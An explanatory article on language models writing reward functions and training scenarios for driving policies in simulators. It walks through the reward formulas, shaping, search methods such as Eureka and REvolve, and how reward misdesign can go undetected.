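# Language models as authors of driving rewards and driving scenarios: methods, safety problems and evidence

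## Driving policies, rewards and simulated scenarios

A driving policy is the rule by which an automated vehicle turns what it observes into an action, such as steering, braking or changing lane. Engineers can write this rule by hand or have a computer learn it, often through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program drives a simulated car many thousands of times, receives a number after every step, and adjusts the rule to increase the total. Before training can start, someone has to supply the reward function, which is the formula that produces the numbers, and the traffic, meaning the roads, the other road users and what they do. Engineers have long written both themselves, but researchers have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write them as program code. This raises the questions of whether a car trained on such material drives safely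 and whether anyone would notice if it did not.

### One drive, step by step

The default task in highway-env, a small open-source simulator, is to drive a car on a four-lane highway among fifty other vehicles. The Farama Foundation's *Highway* page lists the settings. Once a second, the policy receives an observation, here a table of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and picks an action: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The simulator then computes where every vehicle will be a second later and returns a reward. An episode is one whole drive, which here ends when the car crashes or after 40 seconds.

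Simulators usually report those two endings separately, as "terminated" and "truncated". MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* describes the same convention for another driving simulator. The difference matters to the learning algorithm because no more reward can follow a crash, whereas a time limit is mostly a convenience of training and the car could have driven on.

The sum of the rewards over one drive is the return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write it as

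G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with t running from 1 to T − 1.

Here τ is the whole drive, s is the state of the simulated world at a given step, a is the action and R is the reward function. The observation is the part of the state available to the policy. R takes both the present state and the next one because a collision caused by an action appears only in the next state. Traffic differs from drive to drive, so the policy is trained to maximize expected return, estimated in practice by averaging over many episodes.

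Most learning algorithms also shrink later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. How far ahead rewards still matter therefore depends on both γ and the length of a step. Knox and colleagues list one urban driving policy with γ = 0.9 and steps of a tenth of a second. A penalty two seconds ahead is then multiplied by 0.9²⁰, which leaves about 12 percent of its full value. A car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres in that time. With γ = 0.99, the same penalty would keep 82 percent of its value.

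### Several aims, one number

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. A safety term can be a fixed penalty for a collision or a penalty that grows as the time to collision shrinks. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if both kept their speed and course. Progress is usually speed or distance covered, and comfort mostly means gentle acceleration. If a reward has no term for one of these goals, it gives the policy no direct incentive to meet it. Nine of the reviewed publications had no comfort term, so their rewards did not directly penalize violent braking.

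The algorithm needs a single number, though, and the usual way to get one is a weighted sum:

r = w₁·safety + w₂·progress + w₃·comfort + w₄·rules

The reward weights set how much saved time makes up for how much extra risk. No setting is neutral, since even a plain sum gives every term a weight of 1. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that designers have no intuitive guideline for choosing the weights. Safety and progress also always conflict, because a parked car is safe and any movement adds some risk.

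A two-term reward is enough to see what a weight can do. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page gives the form common to most highway-env tasks, here with α and β for the weights:

R = α · (v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min) − β · collision

In the highway task, the fraction is 0 at 20 metres per second and 1 at 30. "Collision" is 1 in the step where the car hits something and 0 otherwise. The Farama Foundation's source code sets α to 0.4 and β to 1 by default, and adds a further 0.1 for keeping to the right, which is ignored here. For example, one car might hold 30 metres per second and crash at that speed in second 30, while another holds 24 metres per second and is still driving undamaged after 40 seconds.

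| Collision weight β | Fast drive with crash | Steady drive, no crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 × 0.4 − 1 = 11 | 40 × 0.16 = 6.4 |
| 10 | 30 × 0.4 − 10 = 2 | 40 × 0.16 = 6.4 |

With β at 1, the fast drive that ends in a crash scores much higher than the alternative. The ranking reverses once β exceeds 5.6. If an algorithm settles on the fast drive at the smaller weight, the error is in the reward formula rather than the algorithm.

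The actual highway-env encourages recklessness less than this because, by default, it rescales the reward to lie between 0 and 1, which here means adding 1 and dividing by 1.5. The Farama Foundation says that negative rewards may teach a policy to crash on purpose to end the episode early. For example, if the reward is −0.5 for every second and −1 for a crash, crashing in the first second scores −1.5, while forty safe seconds score −20. Rescaling adds a bonus for every second of survival, so the steady drive scores 30.9 and the fast one 27.3. The fast drive would be ahead again if the car had lasted until second 34 before crashing. The Foundation also states that shifting all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged. This is true if drives never end or all have the same length, but if a crash can cut a drive short, the constant can change which policy is best.

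### Reward shaping

A reward for arriving at the destination measures the right thing, but an untrained policy may never arrive, and then the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards along the way for behaviour they think will help, such as staying near the middle of the lane or overtaking. This is called reward shaping, and Knox and colleagues found it in most of the driving papers they surveyed.

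Rewarding progress towards a goal can go wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards its goal and did not penalise it for heading away. The bicycle rode in circles near the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simpler example with four positions in a line. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, one step forward and one step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1. An agent can then collect more reward by moving back and forth for long enough than by going to the goal.

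Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Assign every state a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising that state is, and make the extra reward for moving from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For a car, Φ could be minus the remaining distance along the route. Without discounting, the car then gains 10 points for driving ten metres forward and loses them if it reverses ten metres. In Klassen's example, a step back now scores −4, so the round trip totals −2, the same as with no bonus.

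This leaves the best policy unchanged because the intermediate potentials cancel when the bonuses are added up. Over a drive of T steps, the discounted bonuses are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, so every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), or just −Φ(s₀) if the potential of the final state is zero. The starting state is the same whichever policy drives, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward can make a worse policy come out best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment.

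Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several standard algorithms, this kind of shaping produces the same learning updates as including Φ in the initial value estimates. The shaping therefore gives learning a head start without changing the goal.

The guarantee only preserves the ranking under the original reward, even if that ranking puts a crash first. It also applies only to the best possible policy, which a training run of limited length may not reach. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications in robotics rely on direct bonuses that carry no such guarantee.

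Cancellation can also be a problem. Knox and colleagues give the reward from the first experiments with CARLA, an urban driving simulator, as a sum of changes, including 1 point per metre gained towards the goal and −2 times the change in the share of the car that is on the sidewalk. A car that moves fully onto the sidewalk loses 2 points. When it leaves the sidewalk completely, the change is negative and it regains them, so apart from discounting, the penalty for the detour adds up to zero.

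### The simulators

Three simulators recur in this research, and they differ mostly in how much of the world they leave out.

highway-env is the simplest. Besides the highway task, the Farama Foundation's *HighwayEnv Documentation* lists merging, roundabouts, intersections, parking and a few more. Cars move by a short set of equations, the kinematic bicycle model in the Farama Foundation's *Kinematics*, which has no tyre grip in it and so no skidding. The default highway has no pedestrians, traffic lights or weather, and the policy reads exact vehicle positions where a real car would have to interpret camera images. The other drivers follow formulas too. As the Farama Foundation's *Behavior* sets out, each accelerates according to

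v̇ = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d*/d)²],

which pulls its speed v towards a desired speed v₀ and makes it brake as the gap d to the car in front falls below the desired gap d*. (In this equation a is the maximum acceleration.) It changes lane only if the car behind it in the new lane will not have to brake harder than a set limit. Some random variation aside, these are attentive and considerate drivers. A policy that trains only among them gets little practice with anyone else.

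CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, *CARLA*, 2017) is a far richer simulator, built on a commercial game engine, with city streets, pedestrians, simulated cameras and 18 combinations of light and weather. Researchers still use it widely; *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, uses six of its towns. Its traffic was basic at release. Cars kept to their lanes, obeyed lights and speed limits and avoided one another. If a car hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian vanished and a new one soon appeared elsewhere. Simulated drivers can behave in more elaborate ways, but somebody has to program that behaviour.

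AirSim, which Microsoft released in 2017, also runs on a game engine and provides camera images and vehicle physics. Microsoft designed it for drones as much as for cars, and it has less built-in traffic and fewer road rules than CARLA. Microsoft stopped developing it in 2022.

None of the three reproduces how people behave in unusual situations, and in all of them the simulated sensor data differs somewhat from real sensor data.

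### Scenarios for training and for testing

A scenario is a road layout, a set of road users and their behaviour over time, which a simulator plays out. The highway task above creates a new scenario in each episode by placing the vehicles afresh. In CARLA, fixing the random seed reproduces the same traffic, so two policies can face the same situation. A safety-critical scenario is designed to bring the vehicle close to a collision, for example by having a child run into the road, which can be staged ethically only in simulation.

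During training, the policy meets thousands of scenarios and adapts to whatever they have in common, including any quirks. A test scenario measures the policy's performance, so it should be new to the policy, and somebody needs to define success beforehand.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained driving policies in one CARLA town and tested them in both that town and a second one. Their reinforcement learning policy trained for the equivalent of 12 days of continuous driving. On a straight, empty road, it reached the goal in 89 percent of drives in the familiar town and 74 percent in the new one. When the destination was unrestricted and there was other traffic, it succeeded in 7 and 2 percent of drives. On that hardest task, a policy trained to imitate 14 hours of human driving fell from 83 percent in the familiar town to 38 percent in the new one. Each condition had only 25 drives per task,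 and methods have improved a lot since 2017, so the success rates are dated. The drop between towns is an early example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a policy is trained and those in which it is used.

A drive in those tests counted as a success if the car reached the goal in time, even if it had hit something on the way. Collisions ended an episode in training but not in testing, where the researchers logged them separately. On the hardest task in the familiar town, the reinforcement learning policy hit another car every 0.58 kilometres on average.

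Writing scenarios by hand is slow. *CARJAN* (2025), which presents a visual tool for writing them, describes scripting in CARLA's Python interface as "code-intensive and error-prone", with small mistakes that can shut down the simulator without a clear diagnosis. Tuning reward weights by trial and error is also tedious. People therefore have an obvious reason to give both jobs to a language model.

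The model can therefore supply the objective, by writing the reward function or by rating the driving directly, and it can supply the scenarios. A program that fails to run is harmless because everyone notices, but mistakes in the reward or the scenarios can go unnoticed. If the reward penalizes collisions too lightly, as it did in the highway example, the policy with the highest return is one that crashes. If every pedestrian in the generated traffic waits at the kerb, a policy that never learned to yield will complete all of its drives without hitting anyone. Human authors make both mistakes too. A high return is no evidence against either mistake, because it is calculated from the same reward in the same traffic.

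## How a language model writes reward code

The simplest way to get a reward function from a language model is to describe the task, ask for a Python function and train a policy on the result. Most researchers add a loop in which they tell the model how well the policy drove, ask for a better function and train again. *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses this loop in highway-env. It is a useful main example because it prints a reward function before and after one revision.

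### The prompt

The first prompt gives the model the role of an experienced engineer and describes the task: reach a high speed, avoid hitting neighbouring vehicles and preferably keep right. It also contains an instruction to consider the number of lanes and the traffic density, guidelines for the code and an explanation of how the simulator's main classes relate. The simulator's source code follows, without the reward function. The model must write a function called `compute_reward` that takes the car's action and returns one number.

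Han and colleagues copied the task description from the simulator's repository, so it lists the same three aims as highway-env's hand-written reward. The model chose the formulas and weights for aims that people had already set. It may also have seen the original reward during training, because highway-env is public. Han and colleagues argue that varying the lanes and traffic kept the model from relying on such public material alone, but this only partly addresses the problem, since the same reward formula works in any traffic.

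Other methods ask for code that returns more than the total reward. The prompt in *RF-Agent* (2026), which covers robot tasks, shows the model an example function that also returns a dictionary where the code can list the value of each term. These values help with revision because a drop in the total does not show which term fell.

### The loop

In plain words, the algorithm of Han and colleagues runs as follows:

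1. Ask the model for several reward functions, each written independently.
2. Train one policy on each function and score the policies.
3. Keep the function whose policy scored best, and stop if the score passes a set threshold.
4. Otherwise, send the model that function, its results and the source code, and ask for a new batch.
5. Go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Each policy trained for 20,000 steps with highway-env's standard learning setup, which its developers had tuned for the hand-written reward. Han and colleagues began with GPT-4 but switched to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, because it was cheaper and gave better rewards. The first rewards did worse than the hand-written one, but after five rounds the new rewards did better. Han and colleagues report an average success rate 22 percent higher.

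In step 4, the model reads a description of the training results, such as collision rates and sometimes a table of figures. The prompt suggests a complete redesign if the results are poor and smaller adjustments otherwise. The model does not see the driving, so it has to guess from summary numbers which line of code caused the problem.

As printed, step 3 compares only the functions in the current batch, so the best member of a bad batch still replaces a better function from an earlier round. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by going back to the previous version whenever every new candidate falls too far below the best result so far. Its model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also writes the reward as separate named modules, so that it can rewrite one term without changing the others. The experiments used robot tasks, not driving. When the older GPT-4o replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash,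 performance on three tasks fell to an average of 41 percent of the full system's. That is one swap on three tasks, but it suggests that results from 2024 models may not reliably predict how current models would perform in the same loop.

### One revision, term by term

Han and colleagues' example shows both versions in one listing. The order of the lines and the label "Fix illogical calculation" beside the collision term indicate that the version with the minimum came first. Here v is the car's speed in metres per second, n is the number of lanes between the car and the rightmost lane, and "crashed" is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise.

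| Part | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | e^(−5·crashed) · (1 − crashed) | e^(−10·crashed) |
| Speed | 1 from 22 to 28, shrinking outside that range | 1 from 20 to 30, otherwise e^(−0.8·\|v − 25\|) |
| Lane | e^(−0.3·n) | e^(−0.2·n) |
| Total | min(collision, speed, lane) | 0.6·collision + 0.2·speed + 0.2·lane |

The corrected collision term hardly changes the output. Both versions give 1 without a crash. After a crash, the old formula gives exactly 0 and the new one about 0.00005. The old formula's output was fine, but the formula was clumsy because multiplying by zero made its exponential pointless.

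The change in the last row, from a minimum to a weighted sum, matters much more. With the minimum, the worst term sets the whole reward. A car driving at an ideal speed in the leftmost of four lanes gets e^(−0.9), or 0.41, and can only improve on that by moving right. The weighted sum gives the same car 0.91, and improving any term now raises the reward. But a step with a crash can now get up to 0.4, where it used to get nothing.

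The task in the prompt was to reach a high speed, but the new speed term gives the same reward at 20 metres per second as at 30, so the policy gains nothing by driving faster than 20. Just below 20, the term drops from 1 to about 0.02, so slowing down for traffic sharply reduces the reward. Han and colleagues counted a drive as successful if the car made 40 decisions without a collision, and they report no speeds. If their final rewards kept this speed term, a policy could have always driven at 20 and still been counted as successful.

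In a more recent example, a revision made the driving worse. Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving*, used GPT-5.2 to improve a reward for steering through curves in CARLA. The model read summaries of the drives and proposed weights and other changes, which people checked before each retraining. In the first round, it recommended new penalties for jerky and oscillating steering and gave progress a weight of only 0.25. The retrained policy made less progress and no longer completed any drives successfully.

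GPT-5.2's diagnosis was that the penalties outweighed everything else, so the policy could limit its losses by crashing early or barely moving. The Farama Foundation warns about this danger of negative rewards. The second round capped the penalties and raised the weight on progress to 0.8, but the policy could then earn a decent return from progress while drifting off the road in long bends. The third round therefore multiplied the progress reward by a factor that shrinks as the car strays from its lane or heading. Over the last 200 training episodes, the median lane error was 0.063, compared with 0.078 with the original reward, and the car spent more steps in curves. Azarafza and colleagues compare the four versions only on steering and give no collision rates.

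### Is the revision worth it?

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared one-pass generation with up to three rounds of revision, mostly on small grid puzzles in which an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. On one of the puzzles, rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one pass gave an average success rate of 58 percent, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Nearly all of that variation came from differences in the reward code, and retraining on the same reward changed the result very little.

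Revision raised the average on that puzzle to 98 percent, close to the hand-written reward's 100 percent. On another puzzle, revision raised the average from 31 to 87 percent, compared with 29 percent for the hand-written reward. But on a third, one-pass rewards averaged 38 percent and revised rewards 54 percent, both below the 64 percent achieved with no extra reward.

The information a model receives between rounds makes a large difference. When Wang and colleagues sent back only the success rate and the mean reward, the success rates on the first two puzzles ended at 69 and 12 percent. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes in reward design raised them to 88 and 71 percent. But the list can also go into the first prompt, so Wang and colleagues also tested one-pass generation with the same list and a complete description of the interface. They compared this with revision on two puzzles,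 with each of Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Ten runs per condition may have been too few to detect a moderate benefit. Still, better instructions may explain some of the apparent learning from feedback. Han and colleagues show that later rewards outperform early ones, but they do not show that revision outperforms the same number of fresh attempts with a better prompt.

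### Source code or a list of variables

Source code shows the model exactly which variables exist and how the simulator calculates them. But the code may be long, unavailable or confidential, and real roads have no source code. The alternative is to give the model a list of variables with short explanations. *LearningFlow* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for urban driving in CARLA.

The list of input variables limits what the reward can contain. Peng and colleagues' example function takes the car's speed and five yes-or-no values: whether the car has collided, arrived, run out of time, reached the target lane or changed lane. With these inputs, it can penalize a collision but not a near miss or following too closely.

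Source code can also mislead the model. Eureka, an influential system that writes rewards for robots, reads source code. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) ran it on a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, and it failed almost completely. They attributed the failure to a gap between the stated task and the code the model received.

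### Writing the curriculum too

LearningFlow uses GPT-4o to write the reward code and also to choose the curriculum, a sequence of training situations that usually runs from easy to hard. It divides the work among four agents, each an instance of the model with its own role and prompt. For the curriculum, one agent analyses training progress and a second picks the next traffic density and how the other cars move, starting with an empty road. For the reward, a third agent analyses progress and suggests terms and ranges of values, such as a collision penalty between −80 and −100, and a fourth writes the code. All four receive success, collision and timeout rates from earlier training, and both the traffic and the reward change while the policy is still learning.

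Peng and colleagues mainly compare their method with AutoReward, an earlier method that they say reads the simulator's internal code and revises the reward only after a full training run. They tested each trained policy 100 times per condition. The table gives the percentage of successful drives.

| Method | Overtaking, low density | Overtaking, high density | Merging, low density | Merging, high density |
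|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (PPO) | 80 | 62 | 89 | 68 |
| AutoReward, first reward | 73 | 48 | 82 | 51 |
| AutoReward, five revisions | 85 | 70 | 94 | 71 |
| LearningFlow without analysis agents | 89 | 69 | 91 | 72 |
| LearningFlow | 97 | 85 | 99 | 87 |

All the remaining drives in these conditions ended in a collision, so even the best policy crashed in 15 of 100 overtaking drives at high density (three cars ahead). In the same condition, LearningFlow also beat standard training with two other learning algorithms, by 22 and 16 points.

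The table does not measure the quality of the reward code on its own. LearningFlow changed the reward and the curriculum together, and no version changed only one. AutoReward was at a disadvantage because Peng and colleagues gave it only the observation part of the source code, to match what LearningFlow received. They also do not specify the reward used for the PPO baseline, so its results cannot be treated as those of a good hand-written reward.

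The policy trained on AutoReward's first reward function crashed in all 100 drives when merging onto an empty road, a result the table leaves out. After five revisions of the function, the policy succeeded in all 100. The first function evidently ran without errors, since it was used to train a policy.

### Leaving the metric to the model

In all of these loops, a person sets the standard of good driving used to compare policies. Cardenoso and Caarls tried to remove this step as well with LEARN-Opt, a system that starts from a written description of the machine and the task. One agent lists the available states and actions, and another writes the reward functions. After training, further agents invent numerical measures of success, turn them into code and choose the best reward by majority vote.

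The LEARN-Opt paper reports tests on five simulated robot tasks, none of them driving, with the small model GPT-4.1 nano. For a four-legged robot told to run as fast as possible, the simulator's original reward gave an average speed of 7.0. The best of ten LEARN-Opt runs reached 8.1, but the average run reached only 5.3. On all five tasks, the average run did worse than the original reward when the researchers retrained policies with new random seeds. When they supplied their own metric, the average for the running robot rose to 7.0.

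Cardenoso and Caarls used their own metrics to pick the best of the ten runs, so the good results still depend on a person's definition of success. If the model also defined success, a misunderstanding of the task could end up in both the reward and the measure meant to detect it.

### Three kinds of error

The first kind is code that does not run, for instance because of a syntax error or an undefined variable. Many systems handle these errors automatically. Wang and colleagues run each function on dummy inputs and, if it fails, return the error message to the model for up to three more attempts. LEARN-Opt also checks that the output has the right type and shape. These retries take little compute because they happen before training. The checks can still miss an error in a line that runs only after a collision if no test input includes a collision.

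The second kind of code runs but computes the wrong quantity. When Peng and colleagues removed the analysis agents, GPT-4o wrote a reward with a reversed operator, which inverted the intended effect of traffic density. In the grid puzzles, some functions used one action's number in place of another's. A retry step accepts such code because it runs without an error and returns a valid number. Better documentation prevents some of these mistakes. After Wang and colleagues described every action and variable in the prompt, an automatic check found no invalid action numbers or undocumented variables, though it would not have detected a reversed operator.

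The third kind of code correctly computes an objective that is incomplete or weights its terms badly. One puzzle reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle about 5 percent of the time. The retry step cannot catch this either, because the program does what its author meant it to do.

Training results can expose errors of the second and third kinds only if the errors affect something the researchers measure. Walking in circles lowers the success rate, so the problem shows up in the next prompt. The reward that Han and colleagues printed has no term for comfort, and neither does the hand-written reward they compared it with. Since their success measure counts only collisions, a car that brakes violently all the way down the highway without colliding would count as a success, and nothing in the results would prompt a change to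 the reward.

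## How candidate rewards are compared and selected

A search that generates sixteen reward functions has to discard most of them, and it uses a score called the fitness measure to decide which to keep. This score evaluates the policy trained with each reward function, not the reward code. In Han and colleagues' highway experiment, for instance, a policy did well if it made 40 decisions without a collision.

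Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, state the problem formally. The search should find the reward function R that makes

F(A(R))

as large as possible, where A(R) is the policy that comes out of training on R, and F is the fitness measure. Training maximizes R, but the search maximizes F, so F is the real objective and the reward is only a means to it. If F counts nothing but collisions, for example, a policy that brakes violently and crashes in 2 percent of drives beats a smooth one that crashes in 3 percent.

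Selecting among candidate rewards can matter as much as writing them. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) tried 17 settings of the weights in a hand-written reward for a simulated car, keeping its four terms the same. The fitness scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, out of a maximum of 1. Luck in training may explain part of the spread, but probably not all of it.

### Greedy search in Eureka

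In each round of Eureka, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and the program trains a policy on each and scores the policy with F. The next prompt includes the best reward and a record of how each of its terms changed during training. This search is greedy because each round builds on a single reward. After five rounds, Eureka returns the best reward from any round, so a bad final batch cannot replace a good earlier result, as it could in Han and colleagues' loop. Eureka runs the whole search five times from scratch, which makes 400 reward functions per task.

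Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks, none of which involved driving. Its rewards beat expert-written rewards on 83 percent of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52 percent. Generating 16 rewards in each of two rounds worked better than generating 32 in a single round. When the prompt contained only the fitness scores, without the values of the separate reward terms, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

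These figures were calculated with the same F used to select the winners. Ma and colleagues retrained each final reward five times, which reduces the influence of a lucky training run but would not reveal a fault in F. They acknowledge that F may not match what people want, and that some tasks may have no F. In one test, they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments on how a humanoid ran. Twenty people then compared videos of the resulting runner with videos of the original Eureka runner, and a large majority preferred the new one. It ran more steadily but a little more slowly, so selecting on speed alone would have favored the original.

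### The circularity of fitness measures

The robot benchmarks came with fitness measures, but for a new task someone has to write one. Hazra and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg dilemma" because anyone who can write a good fitness measure could write a good reward about as easily.

The objection is weaker where success is easy to recognize but hard to reach. On 20 of Eureka's tasks, F is 1 if a pair of robot hands completes the job and 0 otherwise. That F is easy to write, but an untrained policy also needs shaping rewards, and the language model helps by writing them.

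Success is harder to measure in driving. A simple measure, such as whether the car arrived without a crash, leaves out speed, following distance, comfort and consideration for others. If the measure includes those, somebody has to set their weights, and the measure becomes another reward function.

For automatic scoring, Hazra and colleagues wrote a fitness formula that gives −1 for a collision and penalizes extreme speeds and large deviations from the route. Otherwise, it averages a speed score, with full marks between 8 and 11.5 metres per second, and a score for staying within half a metre of the intended path. The hand-written reward they used for comparison also has speed and path terms, but it adds terms for steady steering and for the distance to whatever is in front. The fitness formula has neither of these, so a car that follows too closely and steers jerkily could still get full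 marks if it kept to its speed and path and hit nothing.

### Evolutionary search in REvolve

Hazra and colleagues had people judge the driving. They also replaced the greedy search with an evolutionary one, which keeps many candidate rewards at once. In the AirSim simulator, the policy had to drive for 1,000 steps without crashing, at 9 to 10.5 metres per second, using camera images and a few sensor readings.

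GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 reward functions, and the program spreads them at random over 13 sub-populations, so most sub-populations start with one reward or none. To produce a new reward, the program chooses mutation or crossover with equal probability, then picks a sub-population, favouring those with a higher average fitness. In a mutation, GPT-4 Turbo rewrites one term of an existing reward. In a crossover, it combines the best terms of two. The program keeps the new reward if its policy scores at least as well as the average of its sub-population. Rewards also occasionally migrate between sub-populations. A mediocre reward with one good term can therefore last long enough to pass that term on, whereas Eureka would have dropped it after one round.

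The prompts include what people liked and disliked about the driving. In one printed example, the raters were satisfied with everything except the steering. GPT-4 Turbo changed the steering term from e^(−T·s/0.1) to e^(−T·(s/0.1)²), where s is the standard deviation of the last four steering actions and T is a constant. If T is 1, the new term penalizes erratic steering more (at s = 0.2, the reward falls from 0.14 to 0.02) and small wobbles less (at s = 0.05, it rises from 0.61 to 0.78).

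For the ratings, people watched pairs of clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and picked the better one or declared a tie. Ten raters judged 20 pairs each per generation, or 1,400 judgements over the whole search. Hazra and colleagues turned these into fitness scores with the Elo system, which chess players use. Every policy starts at 1500. If policies A and B have ratings σ_A and σ_B, the expected score of A is

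E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400)).

After the comparison, A's rating changes by 32 · (result − E_A), where E_A is A's expected score and the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A policy therefore gains more points for beating a higher-rated policy than a lower-rated one. If two policies are both rated 1500, each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484.

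Hazra and colleagues ran the search for 7 generations of 16 rewards each. Training one generation took about 50 hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors, so the full search took roughly two weeks. Because the search needed so much computing time, they report results from only two random seeds.

Finally, new raters compared the best policy from each method with the others and with a human expert driving in the simulator. "Auto" marks the versions that used the fitness formula and training statistics instead of human raters.

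| Driver | Search | Selected by | Elo score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | – | – | 1586 |
| REvolve | Evolutionary | Human raters | 1575 |
| REvolve Auto | Evolutionary | Fitness formula | 1529 |
| Eureka | Greedy | Human raters | 1499 |
| Eureka Auto | Greedy | Fitness formula | 1411 |
| Expert-designed reward | Weight tuning | Fitness formula | 1397 |

By the Elo formula, the human driver's 11-point lead over REvolve corresponds to an expected score of 52 percent. A single win between equally rated drivers creates a 32-point gap, so the raters could barely tell the human from REvolve, if at all. REvolve's 178-point lead over the expert-designed reward corresponds to an expected score of about 74 percent.

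Evolutionary search scored 118 points higher than greedy search when rewards were selected by the formula, and 76 points higher when they were selected by people. Replacing the formula with human raters added 88 points to greedy search and 46 to evolutionary search. Both changes seem to help, but the sizes of the gains are uncertain because there were only two seeds and the ratings have no margins of error. The search for the expert-designed reward was also much smaller, covering 17 weight settings compared with 112 reward functions. All the ratings are for the environment used in the search, though Hazra and colleagues also retrained policies on the winning rewards in two new environments.

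Selecting rewards with the formula worked reasonably well. On the formula's own scale, the best reward selected by people scored 0.84, and the best one selected with the formula scored 0.81.

### What raters of short clips cannot see

Ten raters who each compare 20 pairs watch 400 clips per generation. The clips total just under four hours of driving, or at most about 15 minutes for each of the 16 new policies. A policy that crashes once an hour on average is very unsafe, but it has a nearly 80 percent chance of driving for 15 minutes without crashing, so the raters would probably miss the problem. They would almost certainly miss collisions that happen once in a thousand hours.

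Even a crash that appears in the video may have little effect on a policy's score. Each comparison ends in a win, a loss or a tie, so a policy that loses to a given opponent drops the same number of points whether it hit a parked car or wobbled in its lane. Raters can mention the crash in their feedback, but the score does not reflect how bad it was. Video also shows little of how hard a car brakes, and viewers cannot tell whether a narrow gap resulted from good control or luck.

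The reward that won REvolve's search has a hidden flaw of this kind. Its code sets a penalty of −100 for a collision and −10 for driving slower than 4.5 metres per second, but the last line limits the total to between −1 and 1, so both give a reward of exactly −1. In ordinary traffic, crashing still lowers the total reward over the drive, because it ends the drive and all further reward. But a car that has to wait behind an obstacle receives −1 at every step. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Hazra and colleagues used in training, crashing immediately would score higher than waiting for more than about 70 steps, even if every step after the wait earned the maximum of 1. A rater would not suspect this flaw without seeing the policy in a long queue.

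### A vision-language model as the judge

Human raters are slow, and a larger search needs more of them. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) instead used a vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text, to make the comparisons. (The first author, Michel Ma, is not the Ma who led the Eureka work.) The policies raced in Gran Turismo 7, a PlayStation game with detailed vehicle physics, and the prompt specified a driver that wins within the rules and shows good sportsmanship.

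In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, and a filter that needs little compute picks five of them for training. GPT-4.1 then compares all ten pairs of the resulting policies. For each pair, it gets the first lap or the first three minutes of the race, whichever is shorter, in 15-second pieces of video and game data. It describes both cars in every piece, then chooses a winner from the descriptions. A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like Elo but fits all the results at once, ranks the five policies. One of the researchers watches the best policy and writes comments for the next prompt.

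For comparison, Ma and colleagues ran one version with a single reward per round, which left nothing to select, and another in which model-written descriptions replaced the human comments. They ran each version ten times. In the final test, the car started last against 19 built-in opponents. Its collision time and off-course time each had to be no higher than the worst value among five trained copies of GT Sophy, a champion-level racing policy whose reward experts had refined by hand.

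| Version | Runs within both limits | Runs that placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Model selects, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Model selects, no human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

GPT-4.1 selected the rewards in both the first and the last version, so its selection alone did not keep the cars within the limits. A person's comments once per round had a bigger effect. The difference between 10 and 8 out of 10 could easily be due to chance.

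Yet GPT-4.1's individual choices looked reasonable. Ten people who knew the game judged a sample of the same pairs from video, and they agreed with one another 78.54 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74.14 percent of the time (chance would be 50 percent). Its agreement was 71.48 percent without the video and 62.96 percent with only the video, so it relied mostly on the numbers from the game. A simulator can supply such numbers, but they aren't available from a dashboard camera. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at judging video.

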